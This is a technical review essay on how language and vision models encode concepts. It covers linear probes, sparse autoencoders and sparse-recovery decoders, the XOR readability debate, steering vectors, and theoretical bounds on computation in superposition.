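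The results partly support both accounts. Replacing the encoder helps the TopK autoencoder with 100 concepts, as the UAI abstract says. For the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, the dictionary limits performance to a low level, as the later text says. With thousands of concepts, the dictionaries and encoders were both too poor to tell which was the main obstacle. These results therefore don't establish the general claim that the dictionary matters and the encoder doesn't.

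Some figures also differ within the revised text.

| Result | One statement | Another statement |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest recovery score with the true dictionary | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Number of concepts up to which DL-FISTA beats the linear probe | 500 | 1,000 |
| Effect of replacing the encoder with FISTA | No meaningful gain | Consistent gains, largest on unseen combinations |
| TopK dictionary with thousands of concepts | No better than the others | Cosine above 0.9 at all sizes |

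The first difference arises because the higher score is for seen combinations and the lower one is for unseen combinations. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because nearly half of the concepts never occur in the unseen test data, so their correlations can't be measured. A separate experiment with 1,000 concepts supports the higher figure in the second difference, as long as at most 10 concepts are active.

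The last two rows matter more. If the TopK dictionary stays accurate at all sizes, TopK's poor results with thousands of concepts must come from the encoder, and the UAI account would apply to TopK generally. But the plots of the directions during training suggest that the dictionary does not stay accurate, since no method came close to the true directions with 5,000 concepts. Until this is settled, the oracle result is the safest to rely on because all versions share it.

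### Tests on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared these methods on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia-70M, whose layers have 512 dimensions, they trained dictionaries of 2,048 directions and then classifiers on eight collections of labelled texts, each with 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. For Gemma-2-2B, they used a middle layer and 16,384 directions.

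The differences between methods were small. The text states that the autoencoder never beats a probe on raw activations, but it does on AG News, a collection of news articles. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about 24 for each direction, so they may not show what either method can do with more data. Most importantly, the tests compare the methods on ordinary classification without withholding any combination of concepts, so they cannot confirm the explanation for failures on new combinations.

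Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder outputs whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

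Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Choosing on the test data would have favoured the larger set of methods. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them made no meaningful difference when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison with logistic regression on mislabelled training data, the autoencoder probe had no advantage.

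Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to testing new combinations of concepts in eight tasks where they changed the kind of text between training and testing, for instance by translating it or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally performed better on the changed text than the autoencoder probe.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single autoencoder output did this with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. It responded more strongly to the English phrase than to its translations into 15 other languages, and not at all to the French one. The training data had evidently led the researchers to pick an output for "living room in English", which merges the concept with the language of the text. FISTA would not fix this if the dictionary has no direction for "living room" that is independent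 of language.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes relied on irrelevant outputs. For three tasks, they asked a language model to rank eight outputs by relevance and removed the least relevant. On two tasks this raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.02 and 0.05, far less than the original drop. So the main problem was that relevant outputs, such as the one for living rooms, did not work on those texts.

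Earlier results were more favourable to autoencoders. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage on one task in 2024, and Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels themselves first reported a positive result, which became "substantially more negative" as they improved the comparison. The strength of the baseline matters a lot. When both methods used only the last token of each text, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When the autoencoder probes could use each output's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. Once the raw-activation probes could also combine information from the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%.

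Barin-Pacela and colleagues see these findings as an example of the failure they study, and argue that linear readout is not shown to be sufficient just because a linear probe outperforms an autoencoder. The second point is correct, since both methods may perform well below what the activations allow. But the findings don't show that linear readout is insufficient either, because nobody knows the true dictionary of Gemma-2-9B, so there is no oracle for measuring how much better a nonlinear decoder could do. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggest testing this on models whose concepts are known.

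Real networks can also fail on new combinations because their activations may not have the form Wz, whereas the artificial data always do. *BEYOND DECODABILITY*, a study of vision networks, found that linear probes often worked well on networks trained from scratch even though the activations were not sums of one part per concept. These networks did not generalise to new combinations. Activations were such sums only when the training data were highly diverse. In networks without this structure, the concepts are linearly accessible on familiar inputs without being linearly encoded, so a probe's failure on an unseen combination may reflect a change in the encoding itself. A better decoder for y = Wz would not help in that case, because even the true encoding directions for familiar inputs would not describe the new ones.

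## What probes and steering vectors show about encoding

If a linear probe classifies held-out inputs correctly, then one fixed vector b_i predicts concept i on data like the test data. The concept may still lack its own encoding direction, meaning a vector w_i such that changing only that concept in the input always adds a multiple of w_i to the activations. A probe does not test for such a direction, because its positive and negative examples usually differ in many ways. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a concept on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. They place a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require researchers to intervene on the concept and measure how behaviour changes.

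### Readout without an encoding direction

A probe meant to detect one concept may instead detect another that is correlated with it. Suppose a layer encodes concept 1 but nothing about concept 2, and the two have the same value on 95% of inputs. A perfect probe for concept 1 then predicts concept 2 with 95% accuracy, even though two texts that differ only in concept 2 have identical activations. A probe for a concept that has its own direction but some interference could also be 95% accurate, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

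Nonlinear mixing can also make a concept linearly readable. For two binary concepts, a neuron that computes ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 1) outputs 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on a layer with this neuron can detect "both active". A wide layer with random weights has many neurons that switch on at different boundaries, and a linear probe on an untrained network can read many functions of the input because weighted sums of these neurons' outputs can approximate them.

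Small datasets make this problem worse in high dimensions. A linear rule with a threshold can split up to d + 1 points in d dimensions into any two groups, unless the points are specially arranged. A probe trained on 2,400 examples from a layer with 5,120 dimensions can therefore fit even random labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

### The exclusive-or debate

Combinations of concepts can become readable too. The exclusive-or of two concepts is active when exactly one of them is active. If a layer linearly encodes only those two concepts, no linear probe can detect their exclusive-or. The four possible activation vectors are 0, w_1, w_2 and w_1 + w_2. A linear probe would have to give higher readings for w_1 and w_2 than for the other two, but both pairs have the same midpoint and therefore the same average reading.

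In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), a LessWrong post, Sam Marks tried to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that when two concepts are linearly readable from a language model, their exclusive-or often is too, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Marks took statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. To his surprise, the probes detected the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not" almost perfectly. The same was true for the exclusive-or of "contains the word true" and "contains the word banana" in generated text.

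Other tests gave less clear results. One commenter used a different model and tested two concepts, the name in front of a review and the review's sentiment. Probes for each concept were over 90% accurate, but the probe for their exclusive-or reached at most 75%. A probe can score 75% by detecting whether at least one concept is active, which matches the exclusive-or in three of the four cases. In another test, on the small model Pythia-70M, accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

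The original experiment also had a flaw that explains why some probes scored below 50%. Marks split a small, balanced dataset into training and test sets. If statements about India were more often true in the training set, they were more often false in the test set, so a probe that had learned this pattern did worse than chance. He later repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts to check for this problem.

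The algebra shows how little it takes to make an exclusive-or readable. Suppose the activations contain an extra vector u whenever both concepts are active:

y = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + z_1 z_2 u.

If w_1, w_2 and u are linearly independent, fixed readouts recover z_1, z_2 and z_1 z_2 exactly. The exclusive-or is z_1 + z_2 − 2z_1 z_2, so a linear probe can read it too. It can also read every other yes-or-no function of the two concepts.

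But a successful probe does not show which of these functions the network encodes. If x is the value of the exclusive-or, the same activations can be written as

y = z_1(w_1 + u/2) + z_2(w_2 + u/2) − x u/2.

The third concept is "both active" in the first formula, with encoding direction u, and the exclusive-or in the second, with encoding direction −u/2. The probe results are identical under both descriptions.

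The commenters proposed several sources for u:

- **Untrained mixing.** Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B. The name and the negation remained readable, but their exclusive-or did not rise above the 75% baseline. In a commenter's simulation with ten untrained layers, exclusive-ors became readable only if the input contained many copies of each concept.
- **Interference during computation.** If the same attention heads help to compute both concepts, each concept may come out slightly differently when the other is present.
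- **Usefulness.** Shah pointed out that an exclusive-or with "not" may help a model work out what a negated sentence means. This is harder to argue for "true" and "banana".
- **A by-product of other circuits.** A network that computes one yes-or-no function of two concepts may make the others readable with the same neurons.

Interference seems the simplest explanation, because any systematic interaction produces a u. It also predicts a small u, which fits Marks's finding that the name and the negation accounted for much more of the variation in the activations than their exclusive-or did. The shuffled model is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that this architecture does not produce the effect with scrambled weights. Training could still produce the effect by accident.

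The claim can't hold for every combination of concepts when there are many concepts. A commenter proved that a network needs at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions for the exclusive-or of every subset of n concepts to be linearly readable. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 concepts.

The Othello network from the first section also seems to be a counterexample for pairs. A piece is black if either it belongs to the player about to move or white is about to move, but not both. Linear probes read the owner of a piece almost perfectly but its colour much less accurately. If they could also read whose turn it was, which seems likely, then the exclusive-or of owner and turn was not readable.

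Readable exclusive-ors can make probes unreliable. Suppose we train a probe for concept 1 on texts in which concept 2 is always absent. The exclusive-or of the two concepts then always matches concept 1, so the probe gives weight to both. When concept 2 is present, the exclusive-or is the opposite of concept 1. If both signals are equally strong, they cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If concept 1 changes the activations twice as much as the exclusive-or does, it contributes four times as much to the probe's output, so the probe still works. But four such exclusive-ors reversing at once would cancel concept 1's contribution. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements, but truth probes transferred less well from affirmative to negated statements.

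### Control tasks and other checks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. We learn little about the network from a flexible probe that does well on both tasks.

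However, a highly selective probe may still rely on a feature that is only correlated with the target concept. Random labels are unrelated to both, so such a probe does badly on the control task and appears selective. To test other explanations for the score, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights, which shows how much the original network's training contributed, and train a classifier on the text alone, which shows how much the choice of data contributed.

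*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering language models, using 500 concepts at each of four layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Linear probes detected the concepts with an average AUC of 0.940, but even a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Word counts alone were therefore enough for most of the probes' success.

A probe could also do well in training by recognising the writer instead of the concept, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones. The test data partly control for this by including negative examples by GPT-4o-mini that use a related word in a different sense.

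### Encodings that are not one direction per concept

Probes can also succeed when a concept's encoding isn't a single direction scaled by a value. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, p and q are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and day j, counted from 0 to 6, has the activation vector

y = cos(2πj/7) p + sin(2πj/7) q.

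If the days of the week are represented as seven evenly spaced points on a unit circle, a linear probe can identify Monday perfectly. The inner product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. But the best linear readout of the day's number explains only 66% of its variance, because the first and last days are next to each other on the circle even though their numbers are the furthest apart.

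There is also no single steering vector for "two days later", because moving from Monday to Wednesday requires a different vector from moving from Thursday to Saturday. A rotation by two sevenths of a circle works for every day. Engels and colleagues asked the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Moving the activations along the circle changed the answers predictably, so these two models use the circle. GPT-2 could not answer such questions reliably, so we don't know whether it uses its circle.

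We can still write the circle in the form y = Wz by treating each day as a separate yes-or-no concept with its own direction. But we could describe any arrangement of seven points this way, and the description leaves out the order of the days, which a model needs to calculate with them.

Lee and colleagues also describe several language models that represent the numbers they use in two-digit addition on a spiral, and a type of recurrent network that encodes a word's position in concentric layers. In that network, a vector's length therefore carries information that its direction does not.

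In other cases, a concept has a different direction in each context. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied whether, for example, the change from two to three has the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres in 46 image networks. They paired similar images of the same type that differed in the concept, subtracted one image's activations from the other's, and tested whether the differences were better aligned than those of random pairs.

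| Change | Consistent direction within an image type | Direction shared between two image types |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% of cases | 47% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 52% |
| Dry to wet | 98% | 18% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 82% |

The comparison with random pairs is a weak test. In one network trained on labelled images, the average cosine within each image type was about 0.5 for the change from two to three, whereas exact linear encoding with perfectly matched pairs would give 1. Between image types, it was at most 0.05. Sonthalia and colleagues found that networks with more consistent directions within image types also tended to have similar directions across types, so separate directions for each type may be a limitation of weaker networks.

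### When a linear probe fails

A failed linear probe does not show that the concept is absent, because folding can prevent a linear probe from detecting a concept that the layer encodes linearly. The section on nonlinear decoders described a one-dimensional layer that encodes three concepts, at most one active at a time, with the directions 1, 2 and 3. If the four possible activations are equally common, the best linear rule for concept 2 is right 75% of the time, no better than always answering "no", and the best linear estimate explains 7% of the concept's variance. The nonlinear rule "the activation is between 1.5 and 2.5" makes no errors.

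A linear probe may also fail to find a concept because the concept lies on a curve, the researchers' definition differs from the network's, or the probe had too little data. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found linear representations for pairs that often occur together in text, such as countries and capitals, but none for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The two language models in that study may have lacked knowledge of the rarer pairs at the layers tested or stored it in another form, and the negative result does not show which.

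A nonlinear probe can test whether the activations contain the information at all, but it can also compute concepts that the network never computes. For example, if a layer encodes two numbers along separate directions, a probe with a hidden layer can learn to multiply them and so predict their product accurately, even if the network never multiplies them. In the extreme case, if the activations determine the whole input text, a powerful enough probe could answer any question that can be answered from the text.

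In the Othello network, nonlinear probes recovered the colours of the pieces when linear probes could not, which suggested that the network represented colour nonlinearly. Linear probes later succeeded when the concepts were "my piece" and "your piece" instead. A simpler explanation is therefore that the nonlinear probes had computed the colours from these linearly readable concepts.

Sparse inference with a fixed dictionary is easier to interpret than a general nonlinear probe, although it requires the right dictionary. It expresses the activations as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, where the weights are the concept values, so it cannot return a product or an exclusive-or that has no direction in the dictionary.

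### What steering shows

Steering tests whether later layers respond to a vector. As the section on invertible maps showed, adding w_i changes only concept i, whereas adding b_i generally changes other concepts too. In that section's two-concept example, adding w_1 raises concept 1 by 1, while adding b_1, scaled to the same length, raises concept 1 by 1.25 but lowers concept 2 by 0.75. A stronger effect on the target concept is therefore not evidence that a vector is the encoding direction, and a fair comparison has to account for effects on other concepts.

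Early experiments compared two vectors computed from the same labelled data: the weights of a trained probe and the difference in means. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who studied the truth of statements, were among those who found that the difference in means can steer better than the probe's weights. Wu and colleagues confirmed this for far more concepts. In their comparison, a language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

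| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first two methods detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. Wu and colleagues trained a single vector (third row) to detect a concept and to produce it, and it did well at both, so a vector can be good at detecting and steering. Many vectors detect a concept about equally well, and ordinary probe training doesn't favor the ones that also steer. All the vectors scored lower than a simple prompt, which suggests that none of them captures everything the model does when it expresses a concept.

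Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of vectors between the two. If g is the difference in means and C is the covariance of the activations within each class, their vectors are proportional to

(C + λI)⁻¹ g.

When λ is small, the vector separates the classes well because it corrects for other variation, as the readout directions in the second section do. As λ grows, the vector approaches g. All vectors were compared at the same level of side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences.

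The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In all six pairs of model and concept, the best direction for detection was closer to the small-λ end than the best direction for steering. This difference appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The best directions for detection had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for g, but for truthfulness they had only 21–64% of g's steering effect.

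For sentiment, an intermediate vector at first steered 27–56% better than g. When the researchers used matching texts for detection and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. This is a reason for caution about g, which also depends on differences other than sentiment between the two groups of texts.

Linear encoding predicts these results if the other concepts are balanced between the groups, since g then points along w_i. But the results do not prove that the activations have the form Wz. Even if the activations lie on a curve, a difference in means points from one group's mean to the other's, and adding it may steer well just because it moves the activations towards ones that later layers often receive.

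Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes and steering vectors between models, using linear maps fitted to unrelated text. They used a different rule for each, for the reasons given in the section on changes of coordinates. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes, while transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The steering vectors lost more than the probes in 11 of 12 cases, although part of the loss may come from imperfect maps.

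Steering experiments need controls, just as probes do. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards admitting that they did not know an answer, the share of uncertain wrong answers that changed to "I don't know" or something similar rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random vector with the same side effect raised it by only 1 to 9 points, so the effect depended on the direction. Steering also corrected 3–11% of another group of wrong answers, but the random vector corrected 6–9% of them. Without that comparison, the corrections might have been taken as evidence that steering had restored knowledge.

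A probe's reading is not always enough to confirm that steering worked. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) compares probe readings with the probability that the model assigns to the concept, and shows that activation vectors with the same reading can have different probabilities. Activations steered with one of the paper's two methods typically gave the concept a lower probability than activations from ordinary text with the same reading.

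A probe's accuracy also does not reliably predict how well a concept can be steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* cites earlier attempts to estimate steerability from how well a direction separates the two classes, and reports that these estimates do not consistently match the steering results.

### The two vectors of a sparse autoencoder

Garg and colleagues suggest that when an output of a sparse autoencoder corresponds to a concept i, its encoder vector is a candidate for b_i and its decoder vector is a candidate for w_i.

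In the two-concept example, if the concept values are not negative, an autoencoder with one output per concept would rebuild the activations perfectly using the decoder vector (1, 0) and the encoder vector (1, −0.75) for concept 1. The 37° angle between these vectors is necessary because concept 2 would interfere with the reading of concept 1 if the encoder vector equaled the decoder vector.

The training objective supports this interpretation. For given outputs, the best decoder vectors are the coefficients from regressing the activations on all the outputs, which is how Haufe and colleagues estimate encoding directions. This gives the right directions only if the outputs match the concepts. Even then, the encoder vector is less certain, because in superposition no single vector is best for every set of active concepts. Any part of the encoder vector that is orthogonal to all the training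 activations also has no effect on the outputs. The lengths of the two vectors are arbitrary, because doubling one and halving the other (and adjusting the encoder's constant) leaves the reconstruction the same.

Wu and colleagues used encoder vectors for detection and decoder vectors for steering. When they matched outputs to concepts using automatically generated descriptions, the average AUC was 0.695 and the steering score was 0.165. When they instead chose the output that best detected each concept in labelled data, the AUC rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. Evidently, the output that best detected a concept was not the one whose decoder vector steered best. This comparison is between different outputs, so it doesn't test whether encoder vectors are better for detection and decoder vectors are better for steering. A direct test would swap the two vectors of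 the same output and check whether detection and steering both get worse.

The ranking of autoencoders below the difference in means is also disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to the benchmark, reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines in tests on two layers of Gemma-2-9B with texts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

### From observations to claims

The table lists the inferences that each kind of result allows.

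| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe succeeds on held-out data | One fixed vector predicts the concept on similar data | Whether the concept has its own encoding direction or a correlated concept stands in for it |
| The probe does much worse on a control task and on an untrained network | The score depends on what the network learned | Whether the probe reads the target, a stand-in or a combination |
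| A linear probe detects the exclusive-or of two concepts | The activations contain more than the sum of those two concepts' directions | Which further concept the network encodes, and whether it uses it |
| A linear probe fails | The probe found no single vector that reads the concept as defined | Folding, a curved encoding, a poor definition or too little data |
| A nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails | The activations contain the information | Whether the network or the probe computes the concept |
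| Changing only the concept shifts the activations in the same direction in many contexts | An encoding direction in those contexts | Other contexts, and whether later layers use the direction |
| Adding a vector changes the output more than a random vector with the same side effect | Later layers respond to the vector | Whether the vector is w_i, and which other concepts it changes |
| A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations from a few directions | The activations have a sparse description | Whether its decoder vectors are the network's encoding directions |

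## Whether trained networks keep their concepts linearly accessible

The previous sections describe how a layer could use its dimensions, but how it actually uses them depends on training. The main reason to expect trained networks to keep concepts linearly accessible is that each layer typically begins by applying a linear map to the previous layer's activations.

### What the next layer requires

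Elhage and colleagues' argument about the next layer is easiest to make precise for a single neuron, which computes ReLU(⟨b, y⟩ + c). If the neuron is active exactly when concept i is present, then b, with threshold −c, is a linear detector for that concept. Attention heads also begin with linear maps, which turn activations into queries, keys and values. Many language models rescale y to a fixed length before applying these linear maps, but Vompa notes that this multiplies signal and interference by the same factor.

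The argument applies only to detecting a concept, and only on inputs that the network actually receives. It does not guarantee that the concept's value can be read out linearly, as the earlier encoding y = z_1 − z_2 shows.

However, a network may be unable to combine concepts that it can only just detect, as Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Suppose the readings of two concepts lie between 0 and 0.45 when the concept is absent, and between 0.55 and 1 when it is present. A threshold of 0.5 detects each concept without error. A neuron could add the readings to detect whether both are present, but the sum can be as low as 1.1 with both concepts and as high as 1.45 with only one, so no threshold on the sum works. If all readings are within ε of 0 or 1, the sum is above 2 − 2ε with both and below 1 + 2ε with one, so a threshold works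 for any ε up to ¼. Hänni and colleagues prove that when the gap between present and absent can be arbitrarily small, even a whole layer of neurons may fail to make the combination linearly detectable. A network that combines concepts may therefore need to keep them accessible with some margin.

The weak point of the argument is that networks don't have to use one neuron per concept. In a language model, each layer of neurons belongs to a block in which a second linear map adds up the neurons' outputs. Consider again the one-dimensional layer that encodes three concepts with the directions 1, 2 and 3, at most one active at a time. No linear rule detects the second concept, but

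ReLU(y − 1) − 2 ReLU(y − 2) + ReLU(y − 3)

equals 1 at y = 2 and 0 at y = 0, 1 and 3. A single block can therefore decode the concept and give it a direction of its own for later layers to read. The price is three neurons for one concept. How much denser storage such decoders allow is the question that Garg and colleagues leave open.

### Which quantities have to be readable

Even where the argument holds, it applies only to the weighted sums that the next layer computes. A layer computes one weighted sum per neuron, and since all of them are sums of the same d activations, at most d are linearly independent. If a layer with 4,096 dimensions encodes a million concepts, the next layer can compute at most 4,096 linearly independent sums from it. Training creates pressure to keep interference low in the sums that affect the network's output, but not in sums that no neuron computes.

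Those quantities can change from layer to layer. Each block in a language model adds its output to the activation vector and passes the sum on, so a concept encoded early can remain there until a much later block uses it. If the blocks in between remove some of the interfering concepts, the concept may become readable only shortly before the network uses it. A probe on an earlier layer would then fail even though the network later uses the concept.

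Concepts can also be accessible without being used. Hänni and colleagues prove that if concepts are binary and sparse, a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair ("both are active") linearly readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network trained to compute these ANDs, and its pattern of readouts was similar when its first layer stayed frozen at random values. Hänni and colleagues suggest that random weights could also explain the readable exclusive-ors that Marks found, though his test with shuffled weights counts against this. Even so, because random weights can make a concept readable, a successful probe is weak evidence that the network has kept the concept accessible for a purpose.

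### Computing takes more width than storing

Layers must store concepts and also compute new ones from them. Hänni and colleagues study how many neurons it takes to compute the AND of every pair of m binary concepts. The obvious method uses one neuron, ReLU(z_i + z_j − 1), for each pair.

Their method instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the concepts. The neuron subtracts 1 from the number of active concepts in its subset and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. To read the AND of two concepts, we average the outputs of all neurons connected to both. If there are 1,000 concepts and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron is connected to a random 5% of the concepts, about 25 neurons are connected to any given pair.

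- If both concepts in the pair are active and no others are, all 25 neurons output 1, so the reading is 1.
- If one of them is active together with one concept outside the pair, only the neurons that are also connected to the outside concept respond. On average that is 5% of the 25, so the reading is about 0.05 instead of 0.

The 10,000 neurons thus compute nearly 500,000 ANDs with a small typical error, though the error is larger for some unlucky combinations.

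If the input concepts are in superposition, each neuron has to read the sum of its subset from y, and this sum contains interference from every concept in the subset. The required width then grows to about √m according to the theorem for a single layer, or m^(2/3) according to the paper's abstract. A rough calculation gives m^(2/3) if interference has to be small in every neuron, while √m is plausible if averaging over neurons removes some of the interference. Both figures leave out powers of log m, which are not small. The simplest version of the theorem, without superposed inputs, uses a number of neurons of order (log m)⁸, which is over a billion for a million concepts if the logarithm is natural. The results describe how the width grows with m and can't be applied directly to layers of realistic size.

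In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument to prove a lower bound on the number of bits in a network's weights. The argument applies to an architecture that can perform any rearrangement of m concepts, depending on its weights, where a rearrangement moves each concept to the encoding direction of another. There are m! rearrangements and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million concepts, this is 18.5 million bits, so a single square matrix with 16 bits per weight needs a width of at least about 1,100.

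For comparison, the random construction in an earlier section stores a million concepts in about 1,400 dimensions, with a linear readout that never fails if at most three are active. For a trillion concepts, the same formula gives about 2,800 dimensions, while rearranging them takes a width of at least 1.5 million. The gap between the width needed to store concepts and the width needed to compute with them is exponential, but it is large only for far more than a million concepts.

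Adler and Shavit show that, in general, computing m′ new concepts, such as chosen ANDs of pairs, takes at least order √(m′ log m′) neurons if each weight has a constant number of bits. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most order n²/log n new concepts. By the same bit-counting argument, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16-bit weights can rearrange at most about 12 million concepts. The universal AND does not violate this limit because it is one fixed task. A network that had to select particular pairs and pass them on in a given order would need more weights to specify the pairs and their order.

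The bound may be too strict for trained networks, as Adler and Shavit acknowledge. It assumes that the task fixes which output belongs to which new concept, but a trained network can use any assignment, and their bound is weaker when the assignment isn't fixed. It also applies to the width an architecture needs to be able to perform every task in a family, not the width needed for one particular task.

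Their construction uses on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, which is close to the bound. Each concept activates its own random set of neurons, and averaging the activations in this set gives a value close to 0 or 1. To compute an AND, the network routes both concepts to a new random set of neurons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so that only neurons receiving both signals stay active. Adler and Shavit report that their later work with Dan Alistarh found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

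This construction relies on linear accessibility, although no neuron reads just one concept. The step that reads all m concepts and the step that routes them are both linear, so Adler and Shavit combine them into one n × n matrix in advance, and the m separate readings never appear in the network's activations. The construction is practical only for very sparse inputs, because allowing k active concepts multiplies the width by a factor of order k 2^k log m.

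### Several layers as one decoder

A network could also decode its concepts over several layers. In the section on superposition, two layers of neurons were enough to recover all three concepts from two dimensions. With more layers, a network could run an iterative decoder such as ISTA, one pass per layer, and use a concept only after the last pass.

Vompa argues on these grounds that language models can store concepts too densely for linear tools to access. He relies on *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which proves that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out a learned version of iterative soft thresholding. In the paper's setting, the prompt lists the rows of W one at a time, each with the matching entry of y, and the network has to find the sparse vector z. In each layer,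 attention computes the correction to the current estimate and the neurons apply the threshold. Training sets the thresholds and a matrix that speeds up convergence. With high probability, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

The assumptions make this very different from a network that decodes its own activations:

- Each position in the prompt holds a complete row of W and a complete estimate of z, so the network is 2m + 2 dimensions wide. For a million concepts, that is about two million dimensions, and nothing inside the network is in superposition.
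- The prompt supplies W. A network that decoded its own activations would need W, or something equivalent, in its weights.
- There is no noise, and attention uses a ReLU instead of the usual softmax function.
- The proof requires y to have order k² log m entries.

The last requirement matters most here because a linear readout can be made to work on every input with the same order of dimensions. The theorem therefore does not cover the denser storage that only nonlinear decoders can handle. It gives only a sufficient condition, so transformers may well do better. In experiments with m = 20, k = 3 and only 10 entries in y, two 12-layer transformers trained solely for this task predicted further entries more accurately than ISTA or FISTA with 12 iterations. The transformers improved markedly when the active entries always came from the same ten, so they evidently learned which supports were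 likely. These results show that transformers can learn to solve sparse recovery problems stated in their prompts, but not that language models do anything similar with their own concepts.

A network decoding its own activations would also need many neurons. Each pass of ISTA thresholds every concept's estimate, which takes at least one neuron per concept if done directly. A block with 16,384 neurons could not do this for a million concepts, though it could decode a small selection of them.

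Hänni and colleagues describe a more efficient operation that reduces interference among many concepts at once. They prove that a layer of d neurons can do this for up to about d^1.5 binary concepts, again ignoring powers of the logarithm. For d = 4,096, this is about 260,000 concepts. A network about m^(2/3)k² wide can carry out long sequences of logical steps on almost all sparse inputs by alternating these layers with layers that compute ANDs. Without the correction, errors could grow exponentially. However, the correction works only if interference starts at around 1/√d or less, which means the concepts must already be linearly accessible for it to keep them that way.

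In experiments on GPT-2 by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output, which is some evidence of error correction in a real model. Hänni and colleagues cite these experiments but call the evidence weak, which seems right, since a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons.

### Why the number of concepts is unknown

Whether linear readout could suffice in a given layer depends on m and k. We can't count either directly in a trained network, because we don't know the encoding directions and because the count depends on what qualifies as a concept. If any function of the input qualifies, m has no limit.

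Researchers often use sparse autoencoders as a guide to m, but they choose the number of dictionary directions before training, so that number is not a measurement of m. Peng and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on the same activations. Adler and Shavit cite an Anthropic study that found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Anthropic researchers thought it likely that they were still "orders of magnitude short".

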